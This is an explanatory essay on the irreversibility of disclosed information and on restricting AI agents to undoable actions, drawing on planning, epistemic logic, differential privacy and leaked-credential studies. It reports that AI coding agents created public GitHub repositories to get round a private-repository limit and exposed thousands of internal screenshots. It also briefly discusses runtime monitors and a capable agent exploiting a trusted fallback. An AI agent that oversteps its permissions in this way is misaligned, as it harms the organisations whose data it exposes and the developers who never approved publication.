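# Why released information cannot be recalled, and what this means for limiting AI to reversible actions

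## What makes an action reversible, and why is information a special case?

An action is reversible if whoever took it can fully restore the earlier state before anyone outside has seen the change or acted on it. Much ordinary computer work is reversible because software keeps old versions of documents and most programs have an undo command. Disclosure, which happens when information reaches someone who did not have it before, is usually irreversible because deleting the original does not remove other people's copies or memories. This difference now matters in practice to people who build AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them edit files, send messages and spend money without a person carrying out each step.

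Suppose an agent does the paperwork for a small firm. It opens a private price list, changes one discount from 10 to 15 per cent, saves the file and emails the list to a customer. An hour later the owner notices that the new discount is wrong and that the customer should never have had the list. The agent restores the old text from a copy the software kept from before the edit. It may also be able to delete the email from the customer's inbox, but if she has already read it, she still knows the discount and will probably bring it up the next time she negotiates.

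### Three conditions

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, a study that sorts the tools of AI agents by how far anyone can undo their effects, set three conditions for restoring a state exactly:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The actor can already write that state back without another person's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

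An action can meet some of these conditions and fail others. An audit log, which lists who changed what, may hold a complete record of the old state without giving the agent the power to restore it. The price list edit meets all three conditions as long as nobody outside the firm saw the file during that hour. The email fails the condition about outsiders once the customer receives it. Waghmare and Sufi accordingly class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the stored message.

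In classical planning theory, as *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes it, an action *a* taken in state *s* is reversible if some sequence of further actions π leads back to *s*. Whether an action counts as reversible therefore depends on what *s* includes, and a planner's *s* includes only what somebody put into the model.

The same thing happens even in very careful working software. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for running AI agents, written in a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. To count a type of operation as reversible, the paper requires a proof that if an operation *o* succeeds in state *s*, then applying reverse(*o*) to the result gives back exactly *s*. For file edits, the program saves the file's old bytes before each write, and if the file still contains the new bytes, the undo step restores the old ones.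 The proof holds if the storage system returns what it stored, an assumption the paper states explicitly. But *s* here is the content of a file and doesn't include what the customer knows, so even a sound proof of this kind doesn't cover her knowledge.

### Whose state counts

Whether the agent can undo the action depends on whose state we count. If we count only the file, the agent has undone everything. It can perhaps also restore the sender's sent-mail folder and activity log, though a firm would hardly want an agent to erase its own mistakes from the log. If we count the reader, all three conditions fail, because nobody recorded what the customer knew and believed before she opened the email, the agent has no way to return her to that state, and she is the outsider.

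Eisenach and colleagues have a separate grade for this mismatch, "agent-reversible", which sits between "reversible" and "irreversible". It covers cases where the program can restore the agent's own state, but the effect may already have reached the outside world. Rewinding an agent in their system restores the files it changed, but does not bring back a web request or code it has already sent to another server. In their example, an agent with permission to read a secret key and publish files can copy the key into a file and publish it, after which the key is beyond the system's control.

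A private file can raise the same difficulty when several people use it. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a text file, had a second writer change a different paragraph, and then restored the whole file from a saved copy. In all four versions of the test, this returned the file to its earlier state but erased the second writer's work. Another procedure, which compared the saved copy with both sets of changes, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one, but it made no change when both edits fell on the same line. Once another person has built on a change, the actor can no longer assume they are free to restore the old state.

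It is unsettled how to classify a reversible change that also discloses information incidentally. Suppose the agent moves a meeting in a shared calendar and the calendar automatically notifies a guest from another company. Waghmare and Sufi's rules classify such an action by whether the agent can move the meeting back, and treat the notification as incidental. They concede that the boundary between intended disclosure and incidental notification needs clearer guidance. Under the definition used here, the action as a whole is not reversible, even though the calendar entry is, because the guest is a recipient who has learned something. *PROVISO* (2026), a paper on agent security, makes the opposite error. It groups changing state, transmitting data and exposing information together as external effects, and holds that none of them can be withdrawn. That seems right for exposed information but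 is too strict for a change to a private record with a good backup.

### Recall, neutralising and compensation

When people talk of "taking back" information they may mean any of three things, and it is worth keeping them apart.

Recalling information means removing it from every recipient. For example, a payroll clerk who saves a salary file in the wrong shared folder can recall it by deleting it within a minute, before anyone has opened it or any backup has run. This kind of recall is possible only while the information has reached machines but no people, and only if every machine it reached is known.

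Neutralising information leaves it with its recipients but makes it useless. For example, a homeowner can give a guest the code for the front door and change it after the visit. The guest still remembers the old code, but it no longer opens the door.

Compensation makes up for harm already done without restoring the earlier state. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026), which presents an interface for supervising agents, gives the example of an agent that sends a wrong notification and then a message cancelling it. The paper distinguishes this from reversible actions, such as clearing an unsubmitted draft, and from irreversible ones, such as completing a financial settlement. The cancellation is itself a second disclosure, because it tells readers that the first message was withdrawn, and they still know what that message said.

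The owner of the price list can no longer recall it, because the customer has read the email. He can neutralise part of the damage by issuing new prices, which leave the old discount of little use to her, though she has still learned something about how much room he leaves himself to negotiate. If the list also showed another customer's terms, he can compensate that customer with an apology and an offer of money off.

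Software designers do not always keep restoration and compensation apart. Kang and colleagues built a gate that checks each state-changing step an agent proposes and refuses it unless the gate can find an adequate way back. The gate gives every undoing step *u* a score φ(*u*) between 0 and 1, and the score of a whole sequence π is that of its weakest step:

φ(π) = min φ(*u*), taken over all steps *u* in π.

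An exact inverse scores *w*, a human curator's confidence in it. A step that only compensates scores *w*(1 − *l*), where *l* is the loss it leaves behind, such as a cancellation fee. The gate blocks anything that scores below 0.80. With full confidence and a loss of 0.1, a cancellation scores 0.9 and the gate allows the booking. With a loss of 0.3, it scores 0.7 and the gate blocks the booking. An action can therefore pass without being strictly reversible, provided the leftover loss is small. External side effects score zero regardless of the curator's confidence, and a sequence scores only as high as its lowest-scoring step, so a single external side effect blocks the whole sequence.

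Which remedy might work also depends on whether the information went to a computer system, a person or the public. A computer system stores copies, which an administrator can delete if they can all be found. It also uses information in fixed ways, so changing what it accepts, such as a password or door code, can make an old secret worthless. A person can promise to keep the information secret, and may do so, but cannot forget it on request. The public has no list of members, so there is no way to ask everyone who received the information to delete it or keep it secret. Information also passes easily from one kind of recipient to another. If the customer forwards the price list to a trade forum, a disclosure to one person becomes a disclosure to the public.

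### Why designers of AI ask

Engineers faced a similar problem long before language models. They often have a new controller for an aircraft or a plant that performs better than the old one but that nobody can prove safe. Runtime assurance lets such a controller run under a monitor, with a switch to a trusted controller when trouble seems likely. Simplex, designed by the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues, is a standard form of runtime assurance. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Simplex was originally meant to let engineers safely test new controllers on safety-critical systems.

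Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can prove that Bubble Sort, a slow method, always sorts correctly, but cannot prove this of a complicated fast program. They run the fast program in a separate compartment where it can rearrange the items but cannot add, delete or alter any. A short check then tests whether the result is in order. If the fast program finishes late or gets the order wrong, Bubble Sort sorts the items instead. The final list is always correct and usually produced quickly. The check comes before anybody uses the output, which matters for what follows.

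An engineer often cannot tell whether a given command to a moving machine is the correct one. Sha's rule for that case is to reject any command that might lead to instability and allow the rest. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is new and complex. Its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the older 747, which by then had more than 25 years of use. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can keep stable. This is a loose kind of reversibility, since the untested controller can take any action as long as the trusted one can still bring the aircraft back to safety, though not necessarily back to where it was.

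The scheme needs a fallback, a simple and trusted behaviour that the system switches to when its untested part may do harm. Engineers know what that behaviour is for some machines. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) cites Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, whose fallback is a preset manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up. Switching the system off is not always good enough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) points out that nobody should disable a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving, so the car needs a backup that can bring it to a safe state. Other kinds of system will need different backups.

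A backup is hard to specify for an agent that may book flights in the morning and rewrite a database in the afternoon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers AI systems that steer companies or nations, where many routine actions keep things stable, so blocking a harmful action still leaves a need for a different one. A more trusted AI system could supply that action, but a capable agent might predict what the trusted system will do and exploit it. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) proposes the more modest step of restricting a misbehaving agent to reading and searching, which protects records from alteration but doesn't by itself stop the agent from disclosing what it has read. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes how to adapt designs like Simplex to language-model agents as an open question, partly because these agents fail through faulty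 reasoning rather than broken hardware.

Allowing an agent only actions that it or its operators can undo is attractive because undoing an action doesn't require understanding how flights or databases work. Whatever the agent was doing, the fallback is to stop it and restore the last saved state.

Two of the systems already described apply versions of this rule, and their results give some idea of how it affects performance. The agents of Eisenach and colleagues act without asking when the program can undo the result or a human has limited the action's reach in advance. On 37 tasks from a benchmark of command-line work, an agent with only such tools solved 27.0 per cent within three attempts, against 41.7 per cent for the same agent with a general command line and no review. An agent held strictly to reversible actions would presumably solve fewer, because the permitted tools include fetching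 pages from approved websites and sending code to named servers, neither of which anyone can undo. In simulated customer service, the gate of Kang and colleagues raised average task scores in only eight of eighteen combinations of model and business domain, and stronger models often did worse with it. Kang and colleagues warn that these scores do not measure how much harm the gate prevented.

Having people approve each irreversible tool call would not cover the replies that agents write to their users, which are not tool calls but may each tell somebody something new. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8 per cent of nearly a million sampled tool calls appeared irreversible, with an email to a customer as the example. This figure excludes replies to users, and it is rough because Anthropic's model, Claude, assigned the labels and judged each call in isolation.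 Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their guarantees, describing the model's prose to the human as "a channel no token touches", where a token is their unit of permission. An advisory AI acts only through this channel, since its only intended effect on the world is through the answers it gives to people.

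## Why can information not be called back once others hold it?

Unlike someone who returns a borrowed book, someone who returns a document may still have a copy, because copying takes almost no effort and leaves the original where it was. The customer who received the price list can forward it in seconds. Her phone, her employer's mail server and that server's nightly backup may each keep a version without her doing anything. She probably couldn't list all these copies, and the owner certainly can't, because he knows only that he sent one email.

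To recall the list he would need every holder to delete it and every reader to forget it. Leave forgetting aside and suppose, generously, that he has a complete list of 200 holders, that nobody makes another copy while he is writing to them, and that each deletes the file with an independent probability of 0.99. The chance that all of them do so is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134,

or about 13 per cent. On average, two holders keep the file. For a 99 per cent chance of complete recall, each holder could fail no more than about once in 20,000 requests.

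The chance of complete recall depends heavily on the assumption that deletions fail independently. If all 200 copies sit on one mail server and an administrator deletes them with a single command, the command removes all of them or none, and the chance of complete recall is 99 per cent. If failures are spread so that somebody always keeps a copy, the chance is zero. The average number of leftover copies is two in every case, and one is enough for the copying to start again.

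The owner also has no good way to check what the holders tell him. Cryptographers have studied a strict version of this problem, in which Alice sends Bob an encrypted message, changes her mind and wants proof that he has deleted it. Broadbent and Islam (2019) observe in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* that ordinary digital messages cannot supply such proof, because Bob can copy the encrypted file first. Any certificate he sends can show only that he deleted one copy, according to *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020). A signed promise or a search of somebody's laptop has the same limit.

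Broadbent and Islam avoid this problem by using quantum states, which in general nobody can copy. Alice encodes her message in such a state. Bob can wait for the key and decrypt the message, or he can make a measurement that destroys it and produces a string of ordinary digits, which he sends back as proof of deletion. If the proof is valid, he can't recover the message even if he later gets the key.

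But this only helps if Bob has not read the message. Once he decrypts it, he has ordinary text that he can copy freely. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extends the idea to public-key encryption, where the recipient has his own key from the start. *Enhanced Security of Public Key Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2025) argues that a dishonest recipient who already has the key can read the message and still produce a valid deletion certificate, and that no scheme can prevent this perfectly.

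### Why "ignore that" does not restore the earlier state

Deleting every file would still leave the customer knowing what she had read. Human memory is imperfect, but logicians have a simpler model that leaves memory out and asks what a perfect reasoner can conclude from what others tell her. It represents her uncertainty as a set of possible worlds, each a complete way things might be for all she knows. In public announcement logic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) sets it out, a true and fully trusted announcement of *F* removes every world in which *F* is false. If *W* is the set of worlds before the announcement, the set afterwards is

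*W*[*F*!] = { *v* in *W* : *F* is true in *v* }.

Suppose the customer knows that the firm's best discount is 5, 10, 15 or 20 per cent, but not which. The owner lets slip that it is more than 10, which leaves 15 and 20. He then says, "Please ignore that." His request is compatible with both remaining possibilities, so it removes neither. It also can't bring back 5 and 10, because under the rule an announcement can only shrink the set of possibilities or leave it unchanged. The logic also lets us replace any two consecutive announcements with a single one that has the same effect, so the owner's slip and his request together amount to one announcement that leaves 15 and 20.

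Even a remark that seems to reveal nothing can remove possibilities. In a puzzle that the encyclopedia reproduces, Cheryl tells Albert the month of her birthday and Bernard the day, having given both of them a list of ten dates:

- May 15, 16 or 19
- June 17 or 18
- July 14 or 16
- August 14, 15 or 17

Albert says that he doesn't know the date but knows that Bernard doesn't either. The days 18 and 19 each appear only once on the list, so Bernard would know the date if he had heard either of them. Albert can rule that out only if the month is July or August, which leaves five dates. Bernard replies that he now knows the date, which rules out both dates on the 14th and leaves July 16, August 15 and August 17. Albert then says that he knows too, so the month must be July. A bystander who has the list and hears these remarks can work out that Cheryl's birthday is July 16, though neither man has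 mentioned a month or a day. If Albert then asked her to disregard his first remark, she would still know the date.

The model assumes that announcements are true and that everyone believes them, which is unrealistic in many everyday situations, as the encyclopedia notes. People also change their minds, as Belardinelli and Zhang (2026) illustrate in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* with Alice, who believes that she locked her office door until Bob tells her that it was open. If she has already dropped every world in which the door was open, the standard rule leaves her with no worlds and with contradictory beliefs. A common fix ranks worlds by plausibility and lets new information reorder them without deleting any.

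Belardinelli and Zhang propose a different repair for the case where Bob says only that the door *might* be open. If a listener believes a statement φ and hears that φ might be false, their rule adds every world in the model where φ is false to the worlds she considers possible. This works only because the model still contains those worlds, even though she had stopped considering them. *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements* (2026) uses a version of announcement logic that also keeps the discarded worlds, because otherwise nobody could ask what was true in them.

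So in this richer model, the customer can regain possibilities she has ruled out. In the price list example, the owner says that the discount might not be more than 10 per cent after all. If she believes him, 5 and 10 become possible again and she is back to four possibilities. But suppose she had ruled out 5 beforehand, because a friend once got 10. The rule adds every world where the owner's original statement is false, including 5, so she ends up less well informed than she was at the start. The method also depends on making her doubt something true. Asking her to ignore a statement gives her no reason to doubt it, and hinting that it was false is unlikely to work if she has the list in front of her.

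*Nevermind* (Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues, 2024) treats a retraction as a proposal to return the common ground, roughly what the speakers treat as settled between them, to an earlier state that they can work out from the record of the conversation. In one example, Shannon says that Albert will arrive in 15 minutes, then takes it back because he is stuck at work. She is no longer committed to setting the table in time, but she can't then claim that she never said he was coming.

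Listeners can also refuse a retraction. For example, Shannon bets Raymond sixpence that it will rain, then sees the forecast and tries to withdraw, but Raymond says it is too late. A speaker also cannot cancel a promise to Jack by withdrawing it in front of Jonah, at least until Jack hears of the withdrawal.

According to Caponetto's *Actually, Scratch That!*, a retraction cancels a "normative update", which covers things like commitments and permissions. The owner of the price list may therefore be able to withdraw an *offer* of 15 per cent if the customer hears in time and accepts the withdrawal, though the customer will still know what was offered.

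### How small disclosures add up

Suppose a payroll office never releases anyone's salary but answers questions about totals. A user asks for the total pay of all employees, which is £1,240,000, and then for the total for everyone except Jay Doe, which is £1,192,000. The difference, £48,000, is Doe's salary. The user would have learned very little about Doe from either answer alone. *Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning* (2023) uses the same two questions, without the figures, to introduce what it calls reconstruction attacks. Dwork points out in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that protecting individuals is hard even when an organisation fully controls who sees the data and what they use it for, so the problem does not come from weak access controls.

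The usual defence is to add random noise to each answer. Differential privacy gives a way to measure how much protection the noise provides. Microsoft's *Database Privacy* explains the idea as making a system behave in essentially the same way whether or not any one person's data is in it. To state this exactly, take two databases *D* and *D*′ that differ only in one person's record, and let *M* be the procedure that produces noisy answers. The procedure has privacy loss at most ε (epsilon) if, for every set *S* of possible outputs,

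Pr[*M*(*D*) falls in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) falls in *S*],

and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ swapped. It follows from Bayes' rule that seeing the output can multiply or divide a reader's odds between *D* and *D*′ by at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1 that factor is about 1.105. If a snoop gives odds of 1 to 99 (a 1 per cent chance) that Doe's record is in a clinic's database, one answer can raise the chance to about 1.1 per cent at most.

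The bound covers only what the answer reveals because of Doe's own record. If the clinic's figures show that smokers get a certain disease more often, a reader who knows that Doe smokes learns something about him even if he was never a patient.

When the clinic gives several answers with fresh noise in each, the probability of the whole series is the product of the separate probabilities. The factors e^ε multiply, so the epsilons add:

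ε(total) = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε*k*.

This rule is called basic composition. Fifty answers at ε = 0.1 give a total of 5, and e⁵ is about 148. The snoop who started at 1 per cent could in principle now reach 60 per cent. He will usually end up below that ceiling, because the noise in different answers can push his estimate in opposite directions. More careful accounting gives a lower total if we allow a small chance that the bound fails, but that total also rises as the clinic gives more answers.

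In a count of patients with diabetes, for example, one person changes the total by at most 1, and a standard method achieves ε = 0.1 by adding noise with a standard deviation of about 14. If the snoop asks the same question 50 times, gets fresh noise each time and averages the answers, the standard deviation of his estimate falls to 2.

Organisations that use differential privacy often set a limit on total privacy loss, known as a privacy budget, and stop answering when they reach it. They cannot later reduce the total for the same data. Once the snoop has 50 answers, the clinic can refuse the next question, put more noise into future answers or destroy the database, but none of these steps changes the answers he already has. The clinic can ask him to delete them, but it cannot be sure that no copies remain.

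Resetting the clinic's counter to zero every January would change only the bookkeeping. After a second batch of 50 answers about the same records, the actual total would be 10, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000. The clinic could fairly start a new budget for a database of entirely different people.

These totals matter in practice because large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use differential privacy, according to NIST, the US standards agency. A total loss of 5 would not support a software vendor's promise that its product makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database, which is NIST's example of a claim that its guidelines should help organisations assess.

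### What enough approximate answers reveal

Dinur and Nissim (2003) showed in *Revealing information while preserving privacy* that even rough answers can become harmful if an organisation gives enough of them. In their model, a database holds a 0 or 1 for each of *n* people, recording, for instance, whether each has a certain illness. An attacker may pick any group and ask how many people in it have a 1. The system's answer may be wrong by up to *E*.

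First suppose that the attacker can ask about every possible group. She searches for any list of 0s and 1s that fits all the answers to within *E*, and she is bound to find one because the true list fits. Suppose her list has a 1 for *k* people whose true value is 0. One of her questions was about exactly those *k* people. Their true count is 0, so the system's answer was at most *E*. Her list gives a count of *k*, which must be within *E* of that answer, so *k* is at most 2*E*. The same argument limits the opposite mistake to 2*E* people, so her list is wrong about at most 4*E* people in total. In a database of 1,000 people with errors of up to 5, she gets at least 980 right.

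She would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ questions to do this, which is infeasible, so *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) gives the result little practical weight. The theorem that became famous shows that an attacker can recover the database to high accuracy with far fewer questions, about *n* log² *n*, as long as the errors stay below the order of √*n*. For 10,000 people √*n* is 100, so errors of a few people in each count would offer little protection.

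*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out that the result assumes a strict cap on the noise and does not mean that an attacker can uniquely reconstruct every database. The cap may matter less than it seems, since many practical systems use noise without one and attackers have still made progress. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) describes an attack of this family on Diffix, a working system for answering statistical questions. It also tests the method on simulated answers with normally distributed noise, which has no cap. How much the attacker recovers depends on the size of the database, the amount of noise and the number of questions.

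The owner of the data can control the number of questions most easily. In *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, Dwork and Nissim interpret the 2003 result to mean that a database needs so much noise that it becomes almost useless, unless the total number of questions is small compared with its size. They add that this restriction becomes more realistic as databases grow. The study of European statistics similarly concludes that a statistical office can fix a sufficient amount of noise if it fixes in advance how many figures it will publish. If it keeps publishing, the noise has to grow, and in either case the office has to decide how much to add before it publishes.

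### When information goes stale, unread or missing

Even when nobody can recall a piece of information, it may stop being useful, or disappear, without the sender doing anything.

Much information becomes outdated. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty and Barney agree that it will be dry today, and Betty then reads the forecast and tells him that it will be warm enough to swim. The next morning Barney may remember all this perfectly, but it will not help him decide whether to take his swimming things that day. Bussière-Caraes and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old woman solemnly taking back a wish she voiced at five, to visit an amusement park, and her listeners wondering why she bothered.

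Sometimes the sender can make leaked information useless, as when a firm changes a leaked password. But some facts, such as a date of birth or a genetic condition, stay useful to an outsider for decades. Harm can also last after the information stops being useful. News of a planned takeover loses its value as a secret once the companies announce it, but someone who saw it early and bought shares keeps the profit.

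A message may also reach a machine without anyone reading it. If the price list goes into the customer's spam folder and the mail program deletes it after 30 days, she learns nothing from it. The owner is unlikely to find this out, though, and an unread copy can become readable later. As the 2021 study of quantum encryption points out, a recipient can keep an ordinary encrypted file until he obtains the key.

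Finally, people lose information when disks fail or when firms close and throw out their records. The practical skill needed to use a written method can also die out while the text survives. Suppose nobody asks the 200 holders to delete the file, but each has an even chance every year of losing it by accident. After eight years, fewer than one copy remains on average, and there is a 46 per cent chance that none does. This again assumes that the losses are independent and that nobody makes a new copy, so the calculation no longer applies if one holder puts the file in a public archive in the first year.

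## What can be undone after a secret reaches other computer systems?

The owner of the price list can't get his email back, but if he had leaked a door code, he could have changed the code on the lock. Passwords and access keys work the same way. An access key is a long string of characters that one program sends to another to prove that it may use a service. Revoking a key means cancelling it, and rotating a key means cancelling it and issuing a new one. Either step makes every copy of the old key useless, including copies nobody knows about.

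Leaked trade secrets and personal records can't be disabled or replaced. A recipe is valuable because competitors don't know it, and the owner can't make it secret again once they do. A patient can't replace her diagnosis with a new one. Biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, can be disabled only in part. A bank can stop accepting a copied fingerprint, which makes the copy useless at that bank, but the customer can't replace her fingerprint and has to ask everyone else who accepts it to do the same.

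Replacing a stolen key does not undo what somebody has already done with it. If a thief has copied encrypted files along with the key that opens them, a new key protects only what the owner encrypts from then on. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), a study of access keys exposed on websites, cites the Uber breach of 2016. Attackers found a key in code on GitHub and used it to reach private data about 57 million people, which Uber could not replace the way it could replace the key.

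### A key in a public repository

Suppose a developer at the small firm writes a program that fetches stock levels from a cloud service, and she pastes the access key into the code. She keeps the code in a repository, a folder with a full history recorded by a program called Git, and publishes it on GitHub, a website that hosts repositories. Ten minutes later she notices the key, deletes the line and publishes the corrected file. The current version no longer contains the key, but anyone can still open the version from ten minutes ago, because Git keeps old versions so that people can undo their edits.

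She can go further and rewrite the history so that the key never appears in it. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* lists the places where the key may survive even then:

- clones, which are full copies on other people's computers
- forks, which are copies under other GitHub accounts
- pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change and keep their own references to old versions
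- cached pages on GitHub itself

GitHub's administrators can clear the cached pages and the pull requests. They can't delete the secret from anyone's clone, and the owners of forks have to cooperate to remove it there. A colleague with an old clone will put the key back if he runs two routine commands, one to fetch the latest version and one to send back his own. Rewriting the history can also draw attention to the secret. Git gives each saved version an identifier computed from its contents and history, so somebody with an old clone can see that the identifiers no longer match and quickly find what the developer removed.

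GitHub therefore tells owners to revoke or rotate the key first, and says they may not need to rewrite anything afterwards. Its support staff help remove sensitive data only when they judge that replacing credentials can't deal with the risk.

Public archives add copies that the developer may never hear about. In *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*, Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2025) compared successive snapshots of 111 million repositories held by Software Heritage, an archive that keeps old versions of public code even after their owners rewrite them. In about 75,000 repositories, the owners' rewrites had removed files whose names suggested passwords or private keys, but the archive still had those files. The count relies on file names, so some of the files were probably harmless, though a manual check of a random sample found private information. The count also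 misses any secret that was added and removed between two of the archive's visits. Like GitHub, Rapaport and colleagues conclude that only new keys restore security, and that an owner who has issued them has little reason left to rewrite the history.

The ten-minute gap is not very reassuring either, because software looks for leaked keys all the time. GitHub's *Secret scanning public monitoring for enterprises* (2026) describes a service that checks everything public on the site in real time and notifies companies of secrets their staff have leaked. GitGuardian, a security firm, also scans constantly and alerts the account holders. Thieves can run the same kind of program without alerting anyone.

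In May 2026 a GitGuardian researcher contacted the journalist behind KrebsOnSecurity (2026) about a repository that belonged to a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and exposed keys to several highly privileged government cloud accounts. The repository also exposed files detailing how the agency builds, tests and deploys its software. The agency could neutralise the keys by replacing them, but neutralising the files would require changing those processes.

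A program that prints its settings when it starts can copy a key into a log that nobody thinks to clean, but a log at the service that the key unlocks may also show whether a stranger used it. Demir and colleagues contacted a developer who maintained the software inside a radio transmitter that many makers of drones and toys use. He first replied that his leaked GitHub key could only read public code, then checked and found that it gave full access, which would have let a thief insert malicious code into those products. He revoked the key, went through the record of changes and found no sign of tampering. That record would not include anyone who had only read the code.

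One leaked key can also lead to others. The 119 working GitHub keys that Demir and colleagues found opened 9,720 repositories, of which 4,270 were private. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found at least one secret in 32.2 per cent of internal repositories, compared with 5.6 per cent of public ones. An owner who replaces only the leaked key may therefore leave a thief with several others taken from the repositories it opened.

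### How long leaked keys keep working

Replacing a leaked key would solve the problem, but many owners never do it. GitGuardian counted about 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, 34 per cent more than the year before. Of the secrets that worked when it found them in 2022, 64 per cent still worked four years later. For those from 2025, the figure was 77 per cent. If the two groups are comparable, owners who replace a leaked key mostly do so within the first year.

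GitGuardian sells tools for this problem and benefits from alarming numbers, but independent scans give similar results. Techzine's *Large-scale GitLab scan reveals more than 17,000 leaked secrets* reports that a security engineer searched 5.6 million public repositories on GitLab, a rival of GitHub, and found 17,430 keys that still worked. Demir and colleagues, all university researchers, searched 10 million websites and tested the keys they found with harmless requests. They confirmed 1,748 working keys for 14 services, and archived copies of the sites showed that the keys had been public for 12 months on average. That average probably overstates how long a typical leaked key stays usable, because the sample includes only keys that still worked in September 2025 and so misses those that their owners cancelled quickly.

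The researchers then emailed the organisations affected and checked the sites every day for two weeks. The number of keys still visible fell by half, from 1,405 to 706, but the number that still worked fell by only 26 per cent, from 1,175 to 865. The starting figures differ probably because some services blocked the researchers' checks. Many owners therefore deleted the key from the page without disabling it, so anyone with an old copy could still use it. After 172 days, 660 keys still worked, and the number visible had risen again to 1,019, probably because some sites had accidentally republished theirs.

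These owners may have reasons for not cancelling their keys. If the firm's developer has used one key in the stock program, the website and the payroll system, cancelling it stops all three until she has updated each one. GitGuardian says fear of such outages leads owners to leave leaked keys active. Demir and colleagues suggest that some owners think deleting the leaked copy is enough, and that others know the key is unused or harmless.

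### The screenshots that coding agents published

*PixelLeak*, a report that the security vendor Glow published on 29 September 2026, describes a leak with no single key to replace. According to Glow, AI coding agents had published more than 13,000 internal images in more than 900 GitHub repositories, mostly without the knowledge of the developers using them. The developers worked at over 300 organisations, which Glow says include one of the world's largest technology companies and a frontier AI lab, though it doesn't name them.

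A developer asked an agent to change how a screen looked and to show reviewers pictures from before and after. A person can drag a picture into a pull request in a web browser, but agents type commands, and GitHub's command-line tool had no way to attach one. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) reports that the agent first tried a private repository in the developer's own account, but either the upload failed or the reviewers couldn't see the pictures. The agent then created a public repository and put them there, where the reviewers and anyone else could see them.

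Glow reproduced this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a test version of the game Minesweeper. The agent worked out that GitHub can't display pictures from a private repository in a pull request, so it made a public repository. This one staged run is good evidence of how the leak can happen, but little evidence of how often it does. In about a third of the affected organisations, developers were running gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. At one software company, more than a dozen agents saved the trick as a reusable skill within a week, and they uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings of the company's product.

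Glow's figures need some caution because the company sells protection against roughly the danger it reports. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* describes Glow as an endpoint security firm, which protects laptops and similar devices, and the leak happened largely through agents on employees' machines. According to Mynavi News, Glow has not explained how it found and counted the images, or said whether any outsider took copies. The cause of the leak may also be fading, since Mynavi News reports that GitHub added a command for attaching images on 1 September, although the command doesn't work on the version of GitHub that companies run on their own servers.

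Glow advises companies to remove the images everywhere, ask anyone who has a copy to do the same, and rotate whatever a reader could make out in them. How much this achieves depends on the picture:

- **A readable password or key.** The company can replace it, and the picture then no longer matters.
- **A feature due for release.** Its value as a secret ends on the release date, so removal helps if nobody has copied the picture and the date is still some way off.
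- **A customer's records.** Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) describes billing records of a utility company that a large manufacturer's agent had posted. Removal stops new readers. It does nothing about earlier ones, and no new version of the records would make the old one useless.

Even removing the images takes some work. In 93 per cent of cases they were in repositories that employees had created under their own usernames. The company's administrators don't control these repositories and may not know about them, and ordinary scanners don't find the images because they read only text. GitHub has a procedure for removing private information from somebody else's repository, and its policy recommends contacting the user first, but some of those employees have since left the company.

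A company has a better chance of containing a leak that stays inside its own systems. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that an employee at Meta acted on an agent's flawed advice and exposed sensitive data to unauthorised engineers for over two hours. Meta said no user data was mishandled. After a leak like that, a company with good access records can identify and speak to everyone who opened the data. The owner of a public GitHub repository, by contrast, sees only counts of recent visits and clones.

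### What the law restores

The owner of a leaked trade secret can go to court when technical remedies fail, but this may be too late because the legal right depends on secrecy. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court said that a company loses its property right in a trade secret if it discloses it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. A court can order someone who stole the secret to stop using it and pay damages. Such an order may preserve the owner's lead over competitors if few people know the secret, but it can't make published information confidential again.

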